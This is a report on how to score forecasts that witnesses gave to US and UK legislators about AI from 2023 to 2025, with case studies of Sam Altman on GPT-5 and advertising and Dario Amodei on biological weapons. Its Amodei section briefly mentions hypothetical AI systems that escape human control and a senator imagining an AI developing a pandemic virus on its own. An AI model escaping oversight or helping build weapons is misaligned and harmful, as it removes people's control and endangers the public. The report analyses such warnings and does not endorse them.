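# Scoring forecasts made in legislative testimony on AI, 2023 to 2025

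## The hearings and the witnesses

Between 2023 and 2025, committees of the United States Congress and the British Parliament questioned company heads, researchers and critics about artificial intelligence (AI). Many witnesses made forecasts, meaning statements about a future event or ability that could turn out true or false. They spoke about biological weapons, cyberattacks, elections, jobs, competition with China and the arrival of machines as capable as people, and some gave dates. Some of those dates had passed by December 2026, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

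Legislators meant to act on the witnesses' answers. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired several of the sessions, opened the July 2023 hearing by saying he wanted to use it to write "real laws, enforceable laws". A forecast that is too alarming or too calm can end up in a statute or help defeat a bill.

### The technology in 2023

Most of the testimony concerned large language models, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In testimony printed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2024), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explained that developers train these models to fill in the blanks. The model guesses missing words in an enormous body of text, usually the next word, and the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. LeCun said that through many such guesses the model learns to represent meaning,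 style and syntax in several languages. To answer a question or write an essay or computer code, it predicts the next word, adds that word to the text and repeats the step. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. Witnesses often used the word "guardrails" for the safeguards these refusals provide, together with filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

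A model trained like this can write a fluent sentence that is false, an error known as hallucination. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described an example in the Senate Rules Committee's hearing *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). She had asked ChatGPT to write a message to voters about a polling place in Bloomington, and the message directed them to 1234 Elm Street, an address that does not exist in that city.

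OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March 2023, two months before the first hearing. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told senators that OpenAI had spent over six months testing GPT-4 before release (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He hoped such tools would one day help make new discoveries and cure cancer, but said current systems could not yet do so. Blumenthal began the May hearing by playing a convincing clone of his own voice, made by a program trained on his floor speeches, reading remarks that ChatGPT had composed. In July, Anthropic, a rival company, launched its model Claude 2 for American users.

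Witnesses used terms that had no settled definition, most clearly artificial general intelligence (AGI). Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, conceded in September 2024 that the term lacks a good definition, and said that people generally use it for systems roughly as smart or capable as a human. At the same hearing (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. For example, a model that matches experts in written examinations but cannot do a month's work unsupervised comes close to meeting Toner's definition but falls well short of Saunders's.

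Saunders took the charter to mean systems that could act on their own over long periods. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. When asked about a trip, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent looks up flights, compares prices and books seats.

Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet or other ordinary tools alone. The term matters most in the debate on biological weapons. The biotechnology researcher Alexander Titus addressed it in a written statement to senators in December 2023. Titus had asked several teams that were testing whether models could help with such weapons how much of the models' information anyone could find online. To Titus's knowledge, nobody had yet compared the two (Titus, 2023). Without that comparison, a tester can show that a model gives out dangerous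 information, but not that it makes its user more dangerous than a search engine would.

### The hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held half of the hearings in the table below. Blumenthal chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking minority member.

| Date | Committee | Subject | Main witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
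| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Legislation on AI | William Dally (NVIDIA), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| 16 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire Secretary of State), Ben Colman (Reality Defender) |
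| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown University), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Intelligence | National security | Yann LeCun (Meta), Benjamin Jensen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Jeffrey Ding (George Washington University) |
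| 27 September 2023 | Senate Rules | Elections | Steve Simon (Minnesota Secretary of State), Trevor Potter (Campaign Legal Center), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Neil Chilson (Center for Growth and Opportunity), Ari Cohn (TechFreedom) |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | Computing and competition | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
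| 22 June 2023 | House Science | Innovation and the national interest | Jason Matheny (RAND), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) |
| Autumn 2023 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee | Large language models | Developers, academics and officials, over several sessions |

The Senate also held a parallel series of AI Insight Forums, which were briefings for senators and not committee hearings, so they produced no testimony in the sense used here. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted nine forums between September and December 2023, with 165 guests, among them Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Although the hosts, led by the majority leader Chuck Schumer, closed the forums to the public and the press, the statement Titus wrote for one of them, on "doomsday scenarios", is publicly available.

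### The parts of a witness's record

A witness before a Senate committee usually produces several texts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most witnesses must submit a written statement at least a day before they appear, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness reads out or summarises a much shorter version. Senators then ask questions in turn, in some committees for five minutes each, and often send further questions afterwards, which the witness can answer in writing. The committee usually prints all of this with letters and other papers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the May 2023 hearing, includes a single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, that takes up more than 1,200 pages.

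A witness's written statement, spoken testimony and later written answers can differ for ordinary reasons. A witness has only a few minutes to speak and must leave things out. Amodei's written statement in July 2023 covered short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, but in the spoken opening Amodei said he would focus on the medium-term ones, so anyone who watched only that part would have missed most of the scheme. Answers to questions are less prepared, and a senator's phrasing can push a witness towards a firmer or vaguer statement than the written one. Written answers sent later are more prepared, because the witness has had weeks to consult colleagues and lawyers, but they may not come from the witness. The follow-up answers to LeCun's hearing of 19 September 2023 are dated 12 January 2024, and the Senate Intelligence Committee lists them as a response from the company, Meta Platforms.

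Not every hearing produces every part. All three witnesses at the May 2023 hearing answered written questions, but the contents list for the July hearing, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows three prepared statements and no later answers. British committees put more weight on the questioning. House of Commons committees generally prefer to start with questions, according to the House of Commons' *Guide for witnesses giving written or oral evidence* (2016). The House of Lords guide (2018) allows an opening statement of under two minutes, and Lords witnesses can normally expect a list of likely questions in the week before they appear.

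The exact wording of testimony can also be hard to establish. The printed records of the May and July 2023 hearings did not appear until 2024, so readers relied on quick transcripts from the news site Tech Policy Press. The July transcript, by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, renders Amodei's "Anthropic" as "philanthropic" and "Andro", and has Blumenthal worrying about "human extension". The printed record corrects these errors but misspells Mila, Bengio's research institute, as "Milo". Tech Policy Press also published transcripts of the other two Judiciary sessions, by Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, for September 2023 and by Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, for April 2024. Witnesses can change little in the record afterwards. In the House of Representatives they may make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. To correct a point of substance before a Commons committee, a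 witness must submit a separate note, which the committee appends to the evidence.

### Who took an oath

Practice on swearing in witnesses varies a good deal, though press accounts tend to suggest that every witness speaks under oath. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal called swearing in the witnesses "our custom on the Judiciary Committee", and the transcripts show him administering the oath again in July 2023 and September 2024. Each time, the witnesses promised to tell the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. Klobuchar put the same words to the five witnesses at the Senate Rules Committee, which printed each one's "I do".

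The Senate Intelligence Committee's printed record, by contrast, shows no oath before the statements of Jensen, LeCun or Ding, which is closer to the norm. The Congressional Research Service notes that most Senate committees rarely require an oath at legislative hearings and use it more at investigations and confirmations. In the House, the chair decides whether to require one (Congressional Research Service, 2025). *House Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) describes the same general reluctance, though some committees traditionally swear in every witness. Given this general practice, the witnesses at the Senate Commerce and House Science hearings probably were not sworn in, though individual hearings can depart from it.

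The UK's *Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871* lets every Commons committee put witnesses under oath, but the House of Commons tells witnesses that committees have done so only on "extremely rare occasions". A witness who knowingly misleads a committee still commits a contempt of the House. The Lords gave up the general practice of swearing witnesses earlier, for a reason that also applies to forecasts. In June 1857, according to Hansard, the official report of debates, Lord Campbell told the House that a committee had unanimously advised against swearing witnesses who came only to give opinions. Its members thought it "most preposterous" to make someone swear to the truth on a speculative question. They kept the oath for contested facts in private bills, where witnesses disagreed about past events.

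Campbell's distinction fits the AI hearings well. Altman's statement about six months of testing is a matter of fact, so an oath clearly bears on it. When a witness makes a prediction, an oath can at most ensure that the witness honestly believes it.

### The witnesses and their interests

The executives had the most to gain or lose. Altman and Amodei ran companies that sold access to the models under discussion, Dally's company sold the chips that such models run on, and Smith's company had invested heavily in OpenAI. Hawley said in September 2024 that the executives who had given the subcommittee optimistic testimony always seemed to have a significant financial interest in what they were saying. Altman, however, had told senators in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI.

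A commercial interest can favour warnings as well as optimism. An executive who calls a future product dangerous is also telling investors that it will be powerful. One who asks for licences, as Altman did for models above a certain level of capability, may be asking for a rule that only large companies can afford to follow. IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. LeCun argued for sharing models openly, which was Meta's strategy at the time. His written statement (LeCun, 2023) named two employers, Meta and New York University, so he could appear as an executive or as a professor. None of this shows that a witness was insincere, and people often choose their employer because of what they already believe.

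The former insiders brought a different kind of knowledge. Toner had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024 after concluding that the company was not preparing adequately for what it was trying to build. Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta until 2023. They no longer had a product to promote, but people who leave a company over a disagreement have a stake in being right about it. Job titles could also mislead. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Mitchell only as a former Google researcher, but Blumenthal's introduction said that Mitchell then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, and was appearing in a personal capacity.

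Among the academics, Bengio had helped invent the methods behind current systems, and Russell directed a centre for research on keeping AI compatible with human interests. Marcus was a long-standing critic of the dominant approach who had also founded AI companies, one of which Uber bought. Their financial interests mattered less than their published positions, which could gain or lose credibility depending on how their forecasts turned out. The witnesses on the elections panel divided more closely along party lines. The Democratic chair introduced Simon, Potter and Wiley, though Potter was a Republican and a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission. The senior Republican, Deb Fischer, introduced Chilson and Cohn, who came from groups concerned with innovation and free speech.

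Formal disclosure covers little of a witness's financial interest in AI. As the Congressional Research Service described it in 2015, the House's "truth in testimony" rule required witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts from the current and previous two fiscal years, but not shares in an AI company.

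## How a statement in testimony becomes a claim that can be scored

Few witnesses phrase their answers so that someone can score them three years later. They usually answer a senator in a minute or two, and one answer can mix a fact about the present, a plan, a prediction and a worry. A scorer has to separate these before comparing any of them with what happened.

### From words to verdict

The scorer first copies the witness's exact words, the question that prompted them, and anything else the witness said on the subject that day. A paraphrase often makes a forecast sound firmer than it was by dropping "could" or "I think".

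Next, the scorer separates the event, the deadline, the probability and any condition. Many statements lack at least one of these. In the May 2023 transcript by Hendrix, Klobuchar cites a Northwestern study's prediction that a third of the American newspapers that had existed two decades earlier would be gone by 2025. This prediction has an event, a quantity and a date. At the same hearing, Blumenthal asked Marcus how soon self-aware or self-improving AI might be practical. Marcus replied that much greater self-improvement "could happen in two years" and also that it "could happen in 20 years". He was honest that the timing was unknown, but no later event could prove his answer wrong.

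A forecast's deadline runs from the day of the testimony. When a witness gives a range, such as two to three years, the later end is the fair deadline, because an event in the final month would still fit the forecast. If the witness attached a condition, such as Congress adding no safeguards, the scorer must also check whether that condition was met. If it was not, the forecast remains untested.

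The scorer then writes a resolution criterion, the observable fact that will decide whether the forecast was correct, before looking at what happened. Two people who disagree about AI should be able to apply a good criterion and reach the same answer. The criterion should also specify whether the witness predicted a capability or a harm. A statement that models "will be able to" do something concerns capability arrival, so a lack of victims does not refute it, but a prediction that criminals will use the capability needs evidence of realized harm.

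The scorer looks up the outcome and chooses a verdict only after these steps. A forecast held if events met the criterion by the deadline, and failed if the deadline passed without that. It partly held if only some of the predicted things occurred, or if the event came in a clearly weaker form. It is still open if the deadline lies ahead, as with IBM's pledge at the May hearing to train 30 million people by 2030. The verdict "cannot be scored" is for statements so loose that the scorer's choice of reading would decide the result. A prediction with no deadline can never fail, so it earns little credit even when it holds.

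### The Brier score

These verdicts do not measure how good a stated probability was. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to do that for weather forecasts in 1950. The simple version now in common use is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A witness who gave an event a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than a person with no opinion.

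Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, nine times the penalty for a forecast of 30%.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a witness believes the chance is 30% but may state any probability f. By the witness's own belief, the expected score is 0.3(f − 1)² + 0.7f², which simplifies to (f − 0.3)² + 0.21. The witness cannot reduce the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event, but stating 0.3 makes the other term zero. Stating 0.9 to alarm the committee raises the expected score to 0.57, and stating 0 to reassure it raises the score to 0.30.

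A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 30% chance each, about three of them should happen, and the forecaster will look wrong in those three cases. An average over many forecasts is more informative, but it requires many stated probabilities, and witnesses mostly expressed likelihood in words rather than numbers.

### What a hedge costs

Amodei warned senators in July 2023 of a "substantial risk" that AI would help people carry out biological attacks. One reader could take that phrase to mean a 20% chance and another a 60% chance.

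| Reading of "substantial risk" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A friendly scorer who chooses how to read the forecast after the outcome is known can award 0.16 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, and both scores beat those of someone who always says 50%. A hostile scorer can instead award 0.64 or 0.36, both of which are worse than always saying 50%. A forecast without a number should therefore get a verdict but no Brier score.

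The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades comparing political experts' predictions with events, made a related complaint with the journalist Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015). A forecaster who says that something "could" happen, without giving a date, can claim to have given a warning if it happens and can deny having predicted it if it doesn't. As a result, neither the forecaster nor anyone else learns from the outcome.

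Still, a hedge can be the right choice. A witness may have good reason to think a danger is real without having the evidence to support a figure, and a legislature can sensibly prepare for such dangers. But nobody can later use the hedged statement to judge the witness's foresight.

### How people read words of probability

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent's figure was 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the same wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

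Kent and a colleague made a table that matched five phrases to ranges of odds. They reserved "possible" for events whose chances nobody could estimate, banned modifiers such as "serious" before it, and put "could", "may" and "might" in the same class. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. The table never became a general rule.

At about the same time, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to give a percentage for each expression on a list. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark counted a consensus where at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Probably", "likely" and "almost certainly" met that standard, but "could", "might" and "serious possibility" did not. Answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. The most common answer for "could"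 was 50%, which may be the figure people give when they can't infer any odds from a word. Policy officers generally read the expressions as lower odds than analysts did. This matters for testimony because legislators, like policy officers, are listening to specialists.

Wark's respondents also disagreed about vague dates. 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Asked about a "substantial portion", 36% declined to give a figure, and the most common answer among the rest was 20% to 50%. That question concerned quantities rather than risks, so it is only indirect evidence about Amodei's phrase.

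The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, now has an official scale for expressing probability in words. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into seven bands, each with two permitted terms. The table compares part of that scale with the earlier figures.

| Expression | Kent's proposal | Consensus in Wark's survey | ODNI's scale |
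|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |
| Could, might | no odds | none | not included |

Official definitions of probability words do not reliably change how people read them. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested four ways of presenting the ODNI terms on 924 people online. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the text gave the numbers beside the words. Analysts do not always use the scale. One who had worked on thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them had used it, and that its bands were too fine for predictions of human behaviour.

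A scorer should not use any of these tables to convert a witness's words into a number, because the witness never agreed to the definitions, and the survey and official ranges for "unlikely" overlap only between 20% and 30%. Another part of the standard is more useful for testimony. ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that others can later assess their accuracy. Witnesses before Congress have no such rule.

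### Altman on training GPT-5

Two of Altman's answers on 16 May 2023 look precise enough to take through the whole procedure. Hawley asked whether OpenAI would pause development for six months, as an open letter had recently urged. Altman answered, "We are not currently training what will be GPT-5," and added that OpenAI had no plans to do so "in the next six months". Hendrix's rush transcript prints this answer under Hawley's name, but the speaker must be Altman because he describes OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4.

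What OpenAI was training that day and whether it had plans to train GPT-5 are both facts about that day, since a company can truthfully have no plans in May and make some in July. A listener would still infer a forecast that OpenAI would not start training GPT-5 by 16 November 2023. A reasonable criterion is whether, by then, OpenAI had begun the full training run of the model it meant to release as GPT-5.

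OpenAI's own account supports Altman. On 28 May 2024, more than a year after the hearing, the company announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" but did not name the model (OpenAI, 2024).

Press reports complicate this. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation relayed by Fanatical Futurist (2025), OpenAI started a training run in mid-2023 to test a new design for Orion, the project then expected to produce GPT-5. The run was slow, which suggested that a larger one would take too long and cost too much. TechSpot, summarising the same investigation in December 2024, said that Orion had been in development for 18 months, or since about June 2023. The *Journal* linked the mid-2023 run to a project named Arrakis. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, 2023) had described Arrakis differently, as a model that would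 be cheaper to run, which engineers began in late 2022 and abandoned by mid-2023. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and gave the name GPT-5 to another model that August.

By the criterion above, the forecast came true. The mid-2023 run was a trial, and no report places the full training of GPT-5 before the deadline. The forecast would probably have failed under a broader criterion, that OpenAI would do no training towards a successor to GPT-4, and a senator asking about a pause may well have cared more about that. Altman deserves only modest credit for foresight, because he ran the company whose conduct he was predicting. Only OpenAI's internal records from that spring could show whether he described its plans candidly.

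### Altman on advertising

Hawley also asked about AI systems that could use personal data to capture people's attention for profit. Altman shared the concern but said OpenAI "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" and was not trying to build profiles of its users. He later told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia much the same. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey then asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, adding that the company might have no other way to serve some people, but that he really liked the subscription model.

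*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced advertising tests on 16 January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. The tests began in the United States on 9 February for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October, the ads ran in 83 countries and there were more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

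OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising income at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. In early December, after the Cyber Monday shopping peak, its finance chief gave a rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period.

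Altman's answer to Hawley accurately described OpenAI's business in May 2023, when the company charged subscribers and the developers who built on its models. As a forecast, the answer has no deadline and its meaning is unclear. If "wouldn't have an ad-based business model" meant that OpenAI would never sell advertisements, the forecast failed in under three years. If it meant that advertising would not be the company's main source of income, it is consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI called advertising "one pillar" of its business alongside subscriptions, business products and fees from developers. Altman did not promise that OpenAI would never sell advertisements, since he told Booker "I wouldn't say never." The answer to Hawley therefore cannot fairly be scored. The reply to Booker should get no credit as a prediction either, because it fits every outcome.

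Altman's remark about user profiles fits OpenAI's later practice less well. In 2026 OpenAI was choosing advertisements by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. The company says that advertisers cannot see the chats and that users can manage the personalisation. This does not make Altman's answer false, because he spoke in the present tense. Hawley would have had to ask for a commitment with a date to get a lasting assurance.

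### Where bias enters

The choice of quotation can decide the result. Altman can look like he broke a promise or like a careful executive, depending on whether someone quotes only his answer to Hawley or only his answer to Booker. Memorable lines are also a poor sample of what witnesses said, because people tend to repeat forecasts that turn out spectacularly right or wrong. The best protection is to list every forecast in a transcript, including the dull ones, before checking any of them.

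Hindsight is harder to avoid. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely, based on the account, than people who hadn't been told did. Anyone who scores the 2023 hearings in late 2026 already knows many of the outcomes, so they cannot strictly follow the rule about writing the criterion first. They can still base the criterion only on the witness's words and the senator's question, and state the rival criterion wherever it would change the verdict, as it would for GPT-5.

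A scorer can also count one event several times. The arrival of advertisements in ChatGPT bears on Altman's answers to Hawley, Ossoff and Booker, and on Marcus's forecast at the same hearing that highly targeted advertising was "definitely going to come". A scorer who tallied all four would record four results from one business decision.

Counting forecasts separately when they depend on the same event can greatly change a witness's average score. Suppose a witness gives ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven concern separate events that all happen and three depend on a single event that does not. The average Brier score is 0.25 if the scorer counts all ten, no better than saying 50% every time, and 0.11 if the scorer treats the three as one. The scorer should therefore group a witness's forecasts by the event that decides them and count each group once.

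## What the 2023 warning about biological weapons said

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned senators that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. He gave the warning in a written statement and in his spoken opening, and returned to it in four answers. These six versions concern the same event, so they count as one forecast, but they differ in how likely they make the event sound and in whether they are conditional.

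### The wording

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, placed biological weapons among the medium-term risks, those "we will face in two to three years". He wrote that some steps in misusing biology require specialised expertise and knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". This, he wrote, "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

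In his spoken opening, Amodei repeated most of this almost word for word but left out the condition, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record. He instead ended the sentence with AI systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He also dropped the written "could", so the wider range of attackers sounded like a direct result of filling in the missing pieces. He went on to mention Anthropic's own safeguards, from which an attentive listener might have inferred the condition.

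Amodei gave the firmest version of the warning during questioning. Answering Blumenthal, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years" and said he had "kind of stated" this in testimony, though neither of his prepared texts had called them likely. He may have meant that AI systems would probably acquire the ability, which is a stronger claim than the written one, or that a substantial risk would probably exist by then, which adds little to it. His answer was mainly about the need to measure such risks, and he probably did not choose the word "likely" with much care.

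Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei asked for a testing regime soon, and gave 2025, 2026 and "maybe even some chance of 2024" as the years for the biological risks, according to the transcript by Hendrix. He again made his warning conditional, predicting "a really bad time" unless there were limits on what people could use AI to do.

| Version | Time | Likelihood | Condition |
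|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 2–3 years | "substantial risk" | No appropriate guardrails and mitigations |
| Spoken opening | 2–3 years | "substantial risk" | None stated |
| Answer to Blumenthal | 2–3 years | "likely" | None stated |
| Closing answer to Hawley | 2025 or 2026, perhaps 2024 | None stated | No restraints on what AI systems can do |

The written statement is the best text to score, because Amodei had time to choose its words. His closing answer also suggests that he still thought of the forecast as conditional, though he had twice left out the condition.

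The condition is hard to apply because Amodei did not say who had to put the guardrails in place. He told the subcommittee that Anthropic had already trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful requests about biology, and had built systems to identify and disrupt users who broke its rules. If one company's safeguards were enough to cancel the forecast, it was already untestable when he made it.

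That can't be what he meant, because he also warned that the danger might remain even if careful developers succeeded. Someone could build a model from scratch, steal one, or adapt a powerful model that its developer had released openly. When asked about open release, he said that a company running its own model can change it or cut off a user who abuses it, but loses that control once others have a copy. He thought the open models released by then carried fairly limited risks, but he worried about later ones.

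Amodei's warning is best read as a prediction of what models would be able to do without effective safeguards. A scorer should therefore look at openly released models and at tests of models whose developer has left out or removed refusal training. A commercial chatbot's refusal to answer a dangerous question is evidence about its safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the underlying model could answer it.

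### What the forecast rested on

Amodei relied on a six-month study that Anthropic carried out with "world-class biosecurity experts". The study used red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered to brief any senator privately. He wrote that Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results "disquieting".

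This secrecy had a good reason, since a public account of where models help with biological weapons could itself help an attacker. But Amodei did not give the number of experts, the questions they asked or how often the models were wrong, so nobody outside the briefings could tell how far the systems of 2023 were from filling in every step. The officials' reaction suggests that informed people took the findings seriously, though Amodei did not name the officials, and their reaction does not measure what the models could do.

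Anthropic's question partly made the comparison that Titus found missing later that year, because it concerned steps that an ordinary search would not reveal. How much the study could show depended on who did the testing. Blumenthal thought Amodei had once told him that another company used graduate students for the same task. Amodei declined to criticise other companies but said that for biology "the key was" to have world experts and to concentrate on a few things. An expert can recognise whether a model's answer about an obscure step is correct, which a student may not be able to do, but can't easily judge whether a beginner could act on it. The study, as Amodei described it, was therefore better evidence of whether models could give correct answers than of how many people they would turn into capable attackers.

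The two-to-three-year forecast came from extrapolation. Amodei wrote that one could roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give annual growth of about 5.7 times at the low end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times at the high end (5 × 2 × 2). Over the forecast period, the total increase would be between 32-fold (two years at the low rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the high rate).

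Either figure makes it reasonable to expect much better models. Amodei also knew the trend well, having helped to document the steady improvement of AI systems while working at OpenAI in 2018. But he was multiplying the inputs to a model, and gave no rule for converting the product into steps completed in a biological process. A 32-fold increase might have filled every gap, or an 8,000-fold increase might have left one that depends on practical skill. The extrapolation was much better evidence for rapid progress than for a particular date.

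### Matheny's testimony in March

Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the nonprofit research organisation RAND, had "mentioned some similar concerns" on 8 March 2023. Matheny testified under oath that day to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, mostly about national security and competition with China.

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) mentioned biology twice. He listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the challenges the country was unprepared for, along with new cyber weapons and large-scale disinformation. The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because people might use AI to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature".

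Matheny was concerned that AI could make the worst weapons worse, while Amodei was concerned that it could let more people obtain a biological weapon. Either could happen without the other. A model might help a state laboratory design a new weapon but be useless to an amateur, or it might guide an amateur through known methods without producing a new design.

Matheny came closest to Amodei's argument in an answer about cyberattacks. He told Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire that offensive abilities then available only to states could become available to "a much larger number of actors" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In April he told another Senate panel that new bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" were among the things that kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

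Matheny gave no deadline or probability for his warnings about biology, so they cannot be scored. They show that a senior security specialist was also worried about AI and biological weapons before Amodei testified, but they are not evidence for the estimate of two to three years.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, changed the forecast before Amodei began to speak. He said in his opening remarks that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers. He left out the third year, the "substantial risk" and the condition, and credited the estimate to several witnesses. In their spoken openings, neither Bengio nor Russell gave a date for biological weapons. Bengio's timeline was for human-level AI, and Russell mentioned biological weapons only when proposing that companies be required to recall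 AI systems that help terrorists build them.

Blumenthal added that the wait "may be shorter", because chips were becoming faster and more numerous, and algorithms were becoming more effective. Amodei had cited the same three trends to explain the pace of progress. If the estimate of two to three years already assumed that these trends would continue, as Amodei's "straightforward extrapolation" implies, Blumenthal counted them twice.

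Later in the hearing, Blumenthal combined the forecast with one about superhuman AI, which he said was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and imagined a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". Amodei had warned about people misusing AI, and had put systems that escape human control in his long-term category. In the reply containing "likely", he said that truly autonomous models would take longer than the biological risks, though perhaps not "a whole lot more".

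Press coverage the next day was closer to the testimony. In *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Kasperowicz (2023) wrote for Fox News that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks. This wording keeps the hedge and describes a capability, although "a few years" is vaguer than two to three. Kasperowicz also wrote that AI could help people "develop and deliver these weapons". Amodei had discussed attacks in general and missing steps in production, but had not said that AI would help with delivery.

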